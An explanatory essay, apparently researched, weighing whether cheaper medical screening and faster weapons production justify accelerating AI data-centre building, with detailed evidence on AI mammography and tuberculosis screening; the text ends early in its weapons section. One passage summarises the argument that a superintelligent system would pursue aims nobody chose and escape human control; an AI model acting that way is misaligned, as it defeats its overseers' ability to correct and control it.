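# Do cheaper medical screening and defence manufacturing justify building AI data centres faster despite catastrophic risk?

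## The dispute over data centres and the argument in five premises

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are building very large data centres, above all in the United States, where the federal government is helping them to build faster. Many people who live near the sites object to the noise, the water use and the electricity bills. Other critics fear that more computing power will lead sooner to AI systems that nobody can control. Supporters answer that a country should not give up benefits such as cheaper medical screening and faster weapons production for fear of a disaster that may never come. How far these benefits justify building faster depends on technical facts and on distinctions that are mostly missing from the public debate.

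### The building boom

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Most are nothing new. In the Washington Examiner's *Stalling on AI helps China. Unchecked growth shifts the bill to families* (2026), Jacqueline Cartier, a corporate and legislative strategist, points out that they already hold people's bank records, medical files and family photos. An AI data centre is more densely packed and uses more power, because it is filled with chips that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers call this capacity compute and measure it in chips, operations or electrical power.

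The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by running an enormous body of data through a network of adjustable numbers, comparing the output with the correct output, and changing the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeatedly for weeks or months. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the chips must exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them on one site or a few closely linked ones. Inference is running the finished model to do work. The numbers stay fixed, a single request takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, and operators can spread requests over many places. Narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task such as reading mammograms, goes through the same two stages on a far smaller scale. So when someone promises a benefit from a new site, it helps to ask whether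 that benefit requires a model that does not exist yet, more capacity to run an existing one, or neither.

The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Meta's Hyperion complex in Louisiana will draw much more if it reaches its planned size. According to The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers*, Meta plans to pay for seven gas plants with a total capacity of 5.2 gigawatts, in addition to three plants totalling 2.3 gigawatts that state regulators had already approved for the project. Single projects cost billions of dollars, including $15 billion for one near Milwaukee that Oracle and OpenAI will operate. The magazine quotes a former Biden administration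 official who puts total investment in the AI boom above a trillion dollars.

Data centres of every kind used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. Cartier cites a federal projection of 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030 and takes the width of that range as a sign of building "faster than we can measure". The New Republic reports that the International Energy Agency expects only about half of the electricity demand from new projects through 2030 to come from facilities equipped for generative AI.

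Developers also announce data centres faster than they build them. By April 2026 they had delayed or cancelled nearly half of the 12 gigawatts planned for the year, and work was under way on only about a third. Local resistance and shortages of transformers and batteries both explain some of this, and faster permits would not help projects held up by the shortages.

### Three kinds of risk, and the margin

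Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a very large number of people or does comparable damage to society. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but probably not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed few people.

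A tail risk is an outcome with a low probability and a very large loss, named after the thin end of a probability curve. Calling an AI catastrophe a tail risk therefore assumes that it is unlikely, but some of those who fear it most think it is the likely result of present trends.

The total risk from AI matters less to a decision about how fast to build data centres than how much the decision changes that risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% if building continues at its ordinary pace and 5.1% if it speeds up. The marginal risk of building faster is then 0.1 percentage points. Someone who put the total risk at 50% could arrive at the same marginal figure, or at zero.

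Benefits need the same treatment, which advocates often skip. Cartier reports a study by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers, who asked American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. The average was $124.50, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The survey covered tools people already have, so it cannot measure the marginal benefit of acceleration, which is whatever exists only because capacity was larger or arrived earlier.

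### Who argues for building

In August 2026, City Journal published an article that made the case for data centres on medical and industrial grounds. It opens with late-stage trial results for Moderna's melanoma vaccine, for which the company uses AI to choose the mutations that each patient's dose will target. It also cites a report from the AI company Anthropic that its models had designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 biological targets. The article then argues that computing capacity is becoming a basic input to innovation, as electricity was in the last century. If opponents block the data centres, it predicts, computing will cost more, and drugs, diagnoses and factory output will come more slowly. It argues that the neighbours are winning because the burdens fall on them while the gains are spread thinly over the whole economy.

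The essay explains the politics reasonably well. Its examples are weaker as evidence for building faster, because Moderna and Anthropic got their results with existing capacity. It also doesn't address catastrophic risk. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank funded by donations, publishes the magazine.

Joe Lonsdale comes closest to combining the medical and defence arguments in a single case. He co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for governments and defence agencies, and leads the venture-capital firm 8VC. In *Why AI Doomers Have It All Wrong*, Bair's interview for the Daily Wire, Lonsdale predicts that AI will revive American power generation and industrial output and lower prices generally, including for healthcare. He accepts as conditions that data centres should supply their own energy and that the government's use of AI needs auditing. He went further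 on a podcast in May 2026. According to Shortform's summary, *#302 Joe Lonsdale*, he said that AI could halve the cost of healthcare, and he talked about interceptor missiles at around $5,000 per interception instead of millions and about a revival in the production of ships and defence systems.

The healthcare he describes is managing common conditions by mobile phone and refilling prescriptions automatically, rather than scans. Nothing in the summary connects the cheap interceptors to large data centres. He blames state law on who may practise medicine for holding back cheaper care, and if he is right, more computing capacity would not remove that obstacle.

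Lonsdale stands to gain from what he recommends. Of nine US defence start-ups that have recently reached valuations of a billion dollars or more, he founded three and was an early investor in three others, according to the Shawn Ryan Show's description of the episode. Epirus, whose anti-drone weapon came up in the conversation, is his own company, according to iConnections, an investors' network that hosted him in 2026. These interests don't make him wrong, and he presumably invested because he believed what he now says, but they are a reason to want the cost figures from somebody else.

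Paul Driessen, a policy adviser at the advocacy group Committee For A Constructive Tomorrow, also combined medical research with national defence in his case for data centres, published in Townhall in October 2026. By defence he mostly means protection against hackers. He does address catastrophe, stating that AI itself will not destroy humanity and that the risks of going without AI and data centres far outweigh their likely harm, but he offers no argument for the first claim. President Trump's case is more local. *Trump Says You're a Rube If You Don't Want a Data Center* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an interview in which he said that communities that refuse a data centre "are making a mistake", citing jobs and tax revenue.

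### Who argues against

In April 2026 The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, asked what all the building is for, and answered that it is for school essays that students did not write, fake videos, sexual images of children and a war. It argues that infrastructure decisions should rest on what most people get out of AI now, which it says is "not much". It also disagrees with Lonsdale about military uses. He credits Palantir's software with enabling Israel to strike 500 targets in 20 minutes. The magazine writes that a Palantir targeting system assisted the US bombing that killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls under 12, at a primary school in southern Iran. Both examples concern choosing targets rather than making weapons faster, but they show that people who agree about what the technology can do may still disagree about whether it is a benefit.

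Critics on the right have reached similar conclusions by different arguments. Blaze Media's *Almonds feed a people. AI feeds a machine* complains that technology companies have done almost nothing to explain how ordinary lives will improve. In Blaze Media's *The 3 biggest lies justifying massive AI data centers DEBUNKED*, the broadcaster Daniel Horowitz and his guest Michael Cation accept that AI has good uses but deny that these require giant centralised sites. Cation heads a software company, Fractal Web, so he too has a business interest in the industry's direction.

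Local opponents have mostly gone to council meetings instead of writing essays. Over 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data-centre construction, according to figures in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed all four incumbents who had approved a $6 billion project. Residents want to protect their water, their bills and the value of their homes. Data centres can also benefit local people financially. In Quincy, Washington, the property-tax rate is about 70% lower than before the data centres came, City Journal reports, and labour unions tend to favour the sites because they bring construction work.

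The people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, are a separate group with a different complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, give the starkest version of their position in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow these systems without understanding them, and that a system much cleverer than its makers would pursue aims nobody chose. They want an international halt. On this view, a new gigawatt of chips adds to the danger even if it never raises a neighbour's electricity bill, because it leaves researchers less time to learn how to control such a system. The New Republic does not represent this group's view, since it doubts that superintelligence is real.

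Warnings of catastrophe also come from inside the industry, where companies have conflicting interests. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier development, while his own company went on training frontier models. *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026), an essay by a software engineer, argues that a handful of companies are using the fear of catastrophe to lock everyone else out of the technology. That may be so, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and the same companies also want more data centres, which the warnings hardly help them get. Duncan's own worry is cheap, AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, and a bad enough attack of that kind would itself count as a catastrophe.

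### What the polls measure

Most Americans oppose having a data centre built near them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed in March 2026, including 48% strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey. Rasmussen Reports' later *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found 57% of likely voters against and 35% in favour in mid-November, up from 52% against in July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported a steeper rise, from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The levels seem to differ partly because the polls offered different answer choices. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents, for example, said they neither supported nor opposed a local site. Each pollster's trend is therefore probably a better guide than comparisons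 between pollsters.

People mostly give different reasons from the ones the essayists argue about. Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18% each, and 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from worries about AI itself, general or specific. Among supporters, two-thirds cited economic benefits, chiefly jobs, and only small shares mentioned what AI might do for technology or for themselves. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas*, from a January survey, shows a similar pattern, with 39% of adults saying data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good, while 25% thought they were mostly good for local jobs and 15% mostly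 bad.

One of Annenberg's results does bear on the medical half of the case. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas of life in which more people expected AI to help than to harm (57% to 16%). Yet heavy AI users opposed a local data centre about as often as people who never used AI (60% and 64%). People who expect medical benefits may not want to live near a data centre, or they may doubt that the benefits depend on building it. The published results don't show which. In any case, "A poll is not an argument," as Dad Saves America's *The Progress, Peril, and Paradox of AI Data Centers* puts it in a piece that favours construction.

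### Building faster, leaving the pace alone, stopping

Acceleration is policy that makes the buildout faster than it would otherwise be. The clearest example is Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to streamline environmental reviews, make federal land available and speed up qualifying projects, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. Cowan points out in *The Soldier's Servant* that President Biden had already opened federal land to frontier AI data centres, with clean-power conditions that Trump's order removed. Tax breaks also speed up the buildout. Texas expects to lose $3.2 billion in sales tax over two years through exemptions for data-centre developers.

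Leaving the pace alone means companies build as fast as their own money and the ordinary rules allow. A moratorium stops new construction for a time, as New York has done. Because the executive order is already in force, "doing nothing" could mean keeping it. The ordinary rules are a fairer baseline, since otherwise any policy would become neutral as soon as a president signed it.

Much of the published case for building is a case against moratoriums. City Journal warns of what the country would lose by "halting or slowing" construction. The warning may be correct, but it does not follow that pushing to build faster would be worthwhile. A person can consistently oppose both New York's pause and Trump's order.

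People also tend to confuse two claims about the benefits. The modest claim is that the benefits must be counted, so anyone who wants to slow the building because of a possible catastrophe must account for any cancers that would be found later and any weapons that would be delivered later. This is hard to deny, and it means that pointing to a possible catastrophe does not end the discussion. The strong claim is that the benefits are enough to justify building faster. Speakers often argue for the modest claim and then conclude with the strong one, which needs much more support.

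### The five premises

No advocate named above sets out the strong argument in full. Assembled from what they do say, with the gaps filled as favourably as possible, it goes like this:

1. AI makes medical screening cheaper or better and makes arms production faster, and both are worth having.
2. Faster building of data centres brings more of these benefits, or brings them sooner.
3. Faster building adds little catastrophic risk.
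4. The benefits outweigh the risk that it adds.
5. No other policy keeps most of the benefits at less risk.

Premise 1 is partly factual and partly a value judgement. Trials and production figures can test the factual part, but not whether more weapons are a good thing, which depends on who holds them and whether they deter wars or fuel them. A reader who agrees with The New Republic on this could drop weapons from the argument and rely on screening alone, but would then have less benefit to weigh at premise 4.

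Premise 2 links the benefits to the data centres through price. Building more of them puts more compute on sale, which lowers its price and lets the makers of medical and industrial software afford to do more with it. TBPN Digest's *Joe Lonsdale on AI talent wars* (2025) attributes to Lonsdale the view that spending on energy, chips and data centres makes applications "progressively cheaper and faster". The mechanism is sound, but how much it helps a screening programme depends on whether the programme is short of compute rather than radiologists, regulatory approval or money for follow-up care.

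People accept premise 3 for two different reasons. Some think an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible however fast data centres are built. Lonsdale seems to be one of them, since The Holy Grail of Investing's *America's New Military Tech* presents him as seeing AI as an industrial revolution rather than an "existential" technology. Others accept that the danger is real but think American building hardly changes it because, for example, China would build instead. Evidence against one reason may not count against the other. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject both reasons.

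Premise 4 could be false even if premise 3 is true, because a small added probability of a very large loss can outweigh a certain but moderate gain. How small the added risk has to be depends on how large the benefits are, so judging the two premises requires estimating the risk and the benefits together.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook, and hardly anyone in the public dispute defends it. The argument needs it because a policy can do more good than harm and still be the wrong choice if another policy would do nearly as much good with much less harm. The compromises on offer mainly address local effects. Cartier, for example, wants developers to disclose their electricity and water use, pay for the grid upgrades they cause, submit to security audits and post bonds for clearing the site. These terms may be sensible, but none is designed to lower the chance that a frontier model causes a catastrophe.

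Together, the five premises support building data centres faster, provided that one should choose the policy with the best balance of likely gains and losses. That principle is contested when human extinction is among the possible losses. If a premise is false, this argument fails, but that would not show that data centres shouldn't be built, because there are other reasons for wanting them. *Thank God For Data Centers*, an article in the business newsletter Not Boring, gives one that doesn't depend on medical screening or defence manufacturing. It argues that data centre operators need so much electricity that they will pay for advanced nuclear reactors and other immature technologies until these become cheap enough for everyone else, and that this is good even for people who dislike AI.

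## What AI has done for the cost and results of medical screening

People who promise cheaper screening may mean that doctors spend less time on each scan, that hospitals spend less money, or that patients pay less, and they often add that fewer people will die. The evidence for these claims varies. In breast screening, a large randomised trial has shown that AI reduces how often radiologists need to look at a scan. The savings for hospitals are estimates from economists' models. Some American patients pay more because of AI. No trial has yet tested whether AI prevents deaths.

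### Where the software comes in

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If either sees something suspicious, they confer about whether to call the woman back for more tests. They find cancer in five or six of every thousand women, so they spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong.

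AI can take over some of this work by sorting the scans. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) describes Transpara, a program that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marks suspicious areas. Its makers calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. A hospital can then assign one reader to examinations with low scores and two to those with high scores.

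Screening programmes can also replace the second reader with software. A radiologist and the software read each mammogram independently, and a second person looks only when they disagree. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers simulated this with Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. They then ran the software at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients, and had to reset its thresholds because the new images differed too much from the old ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes keeping both radiologists and adding the software as a third reader, which may find more cancers but saves no reading time.

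A few systems work without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors perform with AI, reports a trial in which software checked retinal photographs of 900 people with diabetes for eye damage. The software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

AI can cut the cost of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) differently, by shortening scans, because time on the scanner is usually the expensive part. An MRI machine measures the coarse and fine patterns that make up an image line by line, so scan time grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines. Measuring every fourth line takes about a quarter of the time, but the standard calculation then produces a picture full of overlapping ghost images. A neural network trained on complete scans can fill in most of the missing data, but it may fill in what is usually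 there and so smooth away a small, unusual growth.

### The Swedish trial and the German study

The best evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each scan. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score, and one read the rest. Double reading of 100 examinations takes 200 readings. If only ten examinations get a second reader, the total is 110, or 45% fewer. The researchers measured a 44% fall in readings.

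Sánchez reports that the radiologists also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. This is an increase of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51%. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if those cancers would have caused harm. One test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, often because the woman has noticed a lump, and tend to be more advanced. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers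 had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial therefore supports the claim that radiologists can skip almost half the readings without missing many more dangerous cancers, but it does not establish that they miss fewer. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though the researchers offered these counts only as description.

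The German study, PRAIM, is larger but harder to interpret. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from the company Vara. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist passed a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspect area and the radiologist had to reconsider. The alert came only after the radiologist's own reading, so it could not bias the initial judgement. In the AI group, it led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the radiologists would otherwise have missed at that reading. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among scans that the software had tagged as normal.

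After statistical adjustment, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while radiologists called women back at about the same rate (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). The adjustment matters a lot because some radiologists had used the AI viewer to get quickly through the scans tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the difficult ones, so the two groups of scans were not alike. In the raw figures, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The researchers tested their correction in several ways and it held up, but the result still depends on it, and some of them work for Vara. The study's agreement with MASAI on detection is a better reason to believe the result than its size.

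PRAIM provides limited evidence on staff time because the researchers could time radiologists only when they used the AI viewer. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds for an untagged scan and 99 seconds for one that triggered the safety net. These timings suggest that MASAI's 44% reduction in readings overstates the hours saved, because the readings eliminated were second looks at lower-scoring scans, which are probably quicker to read.

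### Tuberculosis, where there may be no radiologist

In Sweden the software is an alternative to two trained readers, but in much of the world there is no trained reader to replace. Tuberculosis killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024, according to *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening*, and about one in four people with active disease goes undiagnosed or unreported. Asking about symptoms misses many of them. Surveys in Africa and Asia cited in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that 40% to 79% of people with infectious tuberculosis did not report typical symptoms such as a long-lasting cough. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease in people who feel well, but someone has to read it.

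*Scanned*, by Min, Halton and colleagues at Médecins Sans Frontières (2025), explains that the software usually scores how likely tuberculosis is, for example from 0 to 100. Health workers send people above a chosen score for a sputum test. The World Health Organization recommends such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over.

Software can detect far more tuberculosis cases than radiologists do in current practice. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* tested software on existing X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 county and township facilities around Yichang, China. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of these patients. The software flagged 229 of them (84%), while the radiologists' original reports had identified 70 (26%). A program can always catch more cases by flagging more people, so the comparison also needs the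 number of false alarms. Because the study used old images, no patient got treatment sooner.

The cost evidence is also more favourable than for mammography, though most of it is modelled. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* cites several retrospective studies in which sorting people by X-ray first cut use of an expensive molecular test by over 60% while catching more than 90% of cases. In a Philippine model, AI reading found 1,197 more cases than human reading over ten years, prevented 55 deaths, and lowered the extra cost per facility by 9%. An Indian assessment found that AI cost less than routine care and detected more cases.

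The software doesn't remove the other costs. *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis*, a costing study from Uganda, emphasises that mobile screening needs a lot of staff and equipment. Staff still have to drive the X-ray machine to villages, test sputum and supply months of drugs.

### From minutes saved to money saved

Lyth and colleagues report that a radiologist at Linköping University Hospital costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 mammograms in that time, so each reading takes about two minutes and costs €2.72. They put the AI licence at €1.90 per examination. The saving per woman screened is the cost of the readings avoided minus the cost of the AI.

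Linköping sends only examinations scoring 8 to 10, about 30% of the total, to two readers, so it saves 0.7 readings per woman. MASAI's stricter sorting saves 0.88. Prices are very different in the United Kingdom, where *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) puts a single reading at £25.11 and the AI at £5.91. The AI figure includes £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computer systems, governance and staff time.

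| Sorting rule and prices | Readings saved per woman | Value of readings saved | Cost of AI | Net saving per woman screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping's rule, Swedish prices | 0.70 | €1.91 | €1.90 | about zero |
| MASAI's rule, Swedish prices | 0.88 | €2.40 | €1.90 | €0.50 |
| MASAI's rule, UK prices | 0.88 | £22.10 | £5.91 | £16.19 |

The same saving in work is worth almost nothing in one country and £16 in another, and nearly all of the difference comes from the cost of a reading. The British figure of £25 per reading looks high. At the radiologist's salary Hill and Roadevin use, about £114,000 a year, £25 pays for about 20 minutes of work, whereas the German radiologists averaged roughly a minute per scan. The £25 includes adjustments for temporary staff, workload and settling disagreements, and much of that spending might continue after the software is introduced.

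Reading mammograms accounts for a small part of the cost of screening. In Linköping, the invitation and mammogram cost about €31 and two readings add €5.45, so even free software that replaced every reader would cut the cost of an ordinary visit by only about 15%. Hill and Roadevin's model, which follows women for life, estimates a saving of £31 per woman invited if AI replaces one reader and £160 if it replaces both. Applied to the 163,016 women who received their first invitation in 2024, these savings come to about £5 million and £26 million a year, or 2.5% and 13% of the programme's spending. By contrast, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* favours software that supports radiologists and projects that software working alone would cost more because of the follow-up it leads to.

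Lyth and colleagues report a larger saving of €59 per woman over a lifetime of screening, all of it from cheaper treatment rather than from reading mammograms. The saving depends on their assumption that every extra cancer the AI finds would otherwise have appeared between screenings, which roughly halves the number of these interval cancers in their model. The final results of the MASAI trial, published later, showed 12% fewer interval cancers at best, so most of that saving is doubtful.

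Hospitals save these sums only if they employ fewer radiologists or hire fewer in future. The UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, so AI there will probably help a stretched service keep up with its scans rather than make screening cheaper. That benefit may be more important than the savings.

### What patients pay

Women in Sweden and the UK pay nothing for a screening mammogram, so AI cannot lower the price for them. In the United States, AI has sometimes raised the price. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, has offered AI analysis of mammograms for an extra $40, which patients usually pay themselves. That is about twenty times what Linköping pays for its licence. The fee may cover more than software, but it shows that the cost of running a program does little to limit what a clinic can charge for it.

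Whole-body MRI is the best example of a falling price in medical screening. Companies sell these scans to healthy people who want to look for hidden disease. In 2025 the American company Function Health began offering a 22-minute scan for $499, while its competitor Prenuvo charged about $2,500. Function's price is lower partly because AI software can produce a usable image from a quicker scan. But Function also sells subscriptions for blood tests and may accept a thin margin on scans to attract subscribers, so the $2,000 gap doesn't measure what AI saved.

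A cheaper whole-body scan may not be good value, partly because false alarms lead to further tests that the $499 price does not cover. The American College of Radiology said in 2023 that there was not enough evidence to recommend whole-body screening for people without symptoms or special risk factors. As an illustration, suppose a scan examines ten organs, each with the same 1.5% rate of false alarms as a mammogram in MASAI. If the errors are independent, a healthy person has an 86% chance (0.985^10) of getting no false alarms, so about one healthy customer in seven would need further tests.

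Joe Lonsdale forecasts healthcare at half the cost, based on practices where one doctor and many nurses follow AI-guided routines, according to Podcast Digest's *Joe Lonsdale on AI, Defense, and American Optimism* (2026). The screening studies can't test that forecast, but they suggest caution about assuming that saving professionals time will lower prices for patients.

### Cancers that would never have done harm

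Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have troubled the patient. Further tests clear up a false alarm, but an overdiagnosed woman does have abnormal cells, so she may have surgery and radiotherapy and believe that screening saved her life. Nobody can tell which women were overdiagnosed, so researchers can only estimate their number by comparing groups.

PRAIM gives the strongest grounds for concern. Radiologists using AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Detection of this condition rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Among the invasive cancers, radiologists using AI found more of the slowest-growing grade and fewer of the fastest-growing.

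The usual reply to concerns about overdiagnosis is that AI finds the same cancers earlier. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that some of the extra in-situ cases would have become invasive by the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. This is some evidence of benefit, since invasive tumours are more likely to be dangerous than in-situ ones, but overdiagnosed invasive cancers would also be small and would not have spread.

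In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If that fall was real, about one in seven of the extra cancers would have become apparent within two years. The others would have turned up at a later screening, years afterwards, or never, and MASAI's figures don't show how many belong to each group.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This increase alone does not prove benefit, because overdiagnosis raises sensitivity too, with each harmless cancer found counting as one caught. If all 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had not changed, screening would have caught 6.4 of 8.16 cancers per 1,000 women, and sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

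Later screening rounds can settle much of the question of whether the extra cancers found with AI are dangerous or harmless. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening than women screened without it, because doctors will have already removed them. If many of the extra cancers were harmless, the number at the next screening should hardly fall. Until researchers publish that comparison, it is reasonable to count an unknown share of the extra detections as harm.

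### What happens to the doctors

Doctors who work with AI may come to rely on it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Readers can also miss cancers because the software fails to flag them. When ten British readers examined cancers that a real program had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it.

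Both experiments included far more errors than a clinic would see. In the first, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. MASAI is a fairer test of the net effect. If Swedish radiologists had missed cancers because they trusted the software too much, those cancers would have tended to appear as interval cancers, and there was no sign of an increase in these.

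Doctors who use AI may also lose skill, which would show only when they work without it. The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after. Different patients or a seasonal change could explain part of the fall, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

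Even if the loss of skill was real, a clinic that always used the software might still detect more adenomas overall, since AI raised the detection rate by 9 and 14 percentage points in two randomised trials. Patients would be worse off if the software failed, the hospital dropped the licence, or the doctor moved to a clinic without it. Screening programmes could guard against this by having doctors work regularly without AI, though that would give up some of the time saved. The gains in detection need the same caution as those in breast screening. In the trial with the larger rise, they came mainly from small adenomas, and neither trial measured bowel cancer or deaths.

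### How many deaths AI screening might prevent

Mammography screening appears to save lives. Hill and Roadevin cite an analysis of cohort studies in which organised programmes reduced breast-cancer deaths by 20% to 30%. That benefit comes from screening itself, which predates AI. No trial has measured what better or faster reading adds to it, so any estimate has to come from modelling.

Hill and Roadevin simulated 100,000 women from their first screening invitation at age 50 until death. With two radiologists, 1,545 died of breast cancer. The number fell to 1,535 with AI alone, 1,506 with one radiologist and AI, and 1,491 with two radiologists and AI. AI therefore prevented 10 to 54 deaths in the simulation. Among the 163,016 women who enter the English programme each year, it would prevent 16 to 88 deaths over their lifetimes, or 64 if it replaced one of the two radiologists. The programme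 would prevent roughly the same number of deaths each year once every age group had spent all its screening years under the new system.

The model's results warrant only limited trust. It estimates that using AI with one radiologist gains a total of 19 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, counted for less when health is poor) per 100,000 women, or about half a year for each death prevented. Discounting future years and subtracting for the distress of false alarms would shrink the total, but such a small figure suggests that many of the women whose deaths were prevented gained little time. Lyth and colleagues' Swedish model estimates a gain per woman almost 60 times as large, because of the assumption about interval cancers that MASAI's results did not support.

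MASAI's results can be used to roughly check the simulation. About 1.95 million women have a screening mammogram in England each year, so a fall of 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 would mean about 400 fewer a year. If we assume that earlier discovery would save one in ten of those women, AI would prevent about 40 deaths a year, which is close to the simulation's estimate. But the confidence interval ranges from about 1,200 fewer interval cancers to 600 more, so on the same assumption the effect could be anywhere from 120 deaths prevented to 60 caused.

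Around 2 million women turn 50 each year in the United States, so Hill and Roadevin's rates would give 200 to 1,100 deaths prevented there annually. The true figure could fall above or below that range, because American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram and many women are screened every year. No trial has shown any effect on deaths, so a defensible range for AI in American breast screening is zero to about 1,100 deaths prevented a year, after decades of use.

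Tuberculosis screening could save more lives. *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening* estimates that 2.7 million cases went undiagnosed or unreported in 2023. In the Philippine model, finding 22 additional cases prevented one death. At that rate, AI reading would prevent about 1,200 deaths a year if it led health workers to find 1% of the missing cases, and about 12,000 if it led them to find 10%. No study shows which percentage is realistic, but it probably depends less on the software than on how many X-ray machines, health workers and drugs poor countries can pay for.

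## What AI has done for weapons production

Nobody appears to have tested AI in weapons production with a trial like the Swedish one in mammography. The evidence that AI speeds up production comes from company announcements, reporters' visits and government audits. Most of it concerns single tasks, such as planning a schedule or cutting a part, and very little concerns finished weapons. Supporters of building data centres faster also have to show that more weapons would be a good thing, a question that hardly arises with finding cancers early.

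### Where AI enters a factory

A computer-controlled milling machine can cut a metal bracket for a missile from a solid block by following a long list of tool movements. Someone has to write that list, choosing the cutting tools, the order of the cuts and the speed of each, which can take days for a complicated part. An arms maker may want only forty brackets, so programming is a much larger share of the cost of each part than it is for a car maker producing a million identical ones. Software that works out the tool movements from the digital design therefore saves the arms maker proportionally more.

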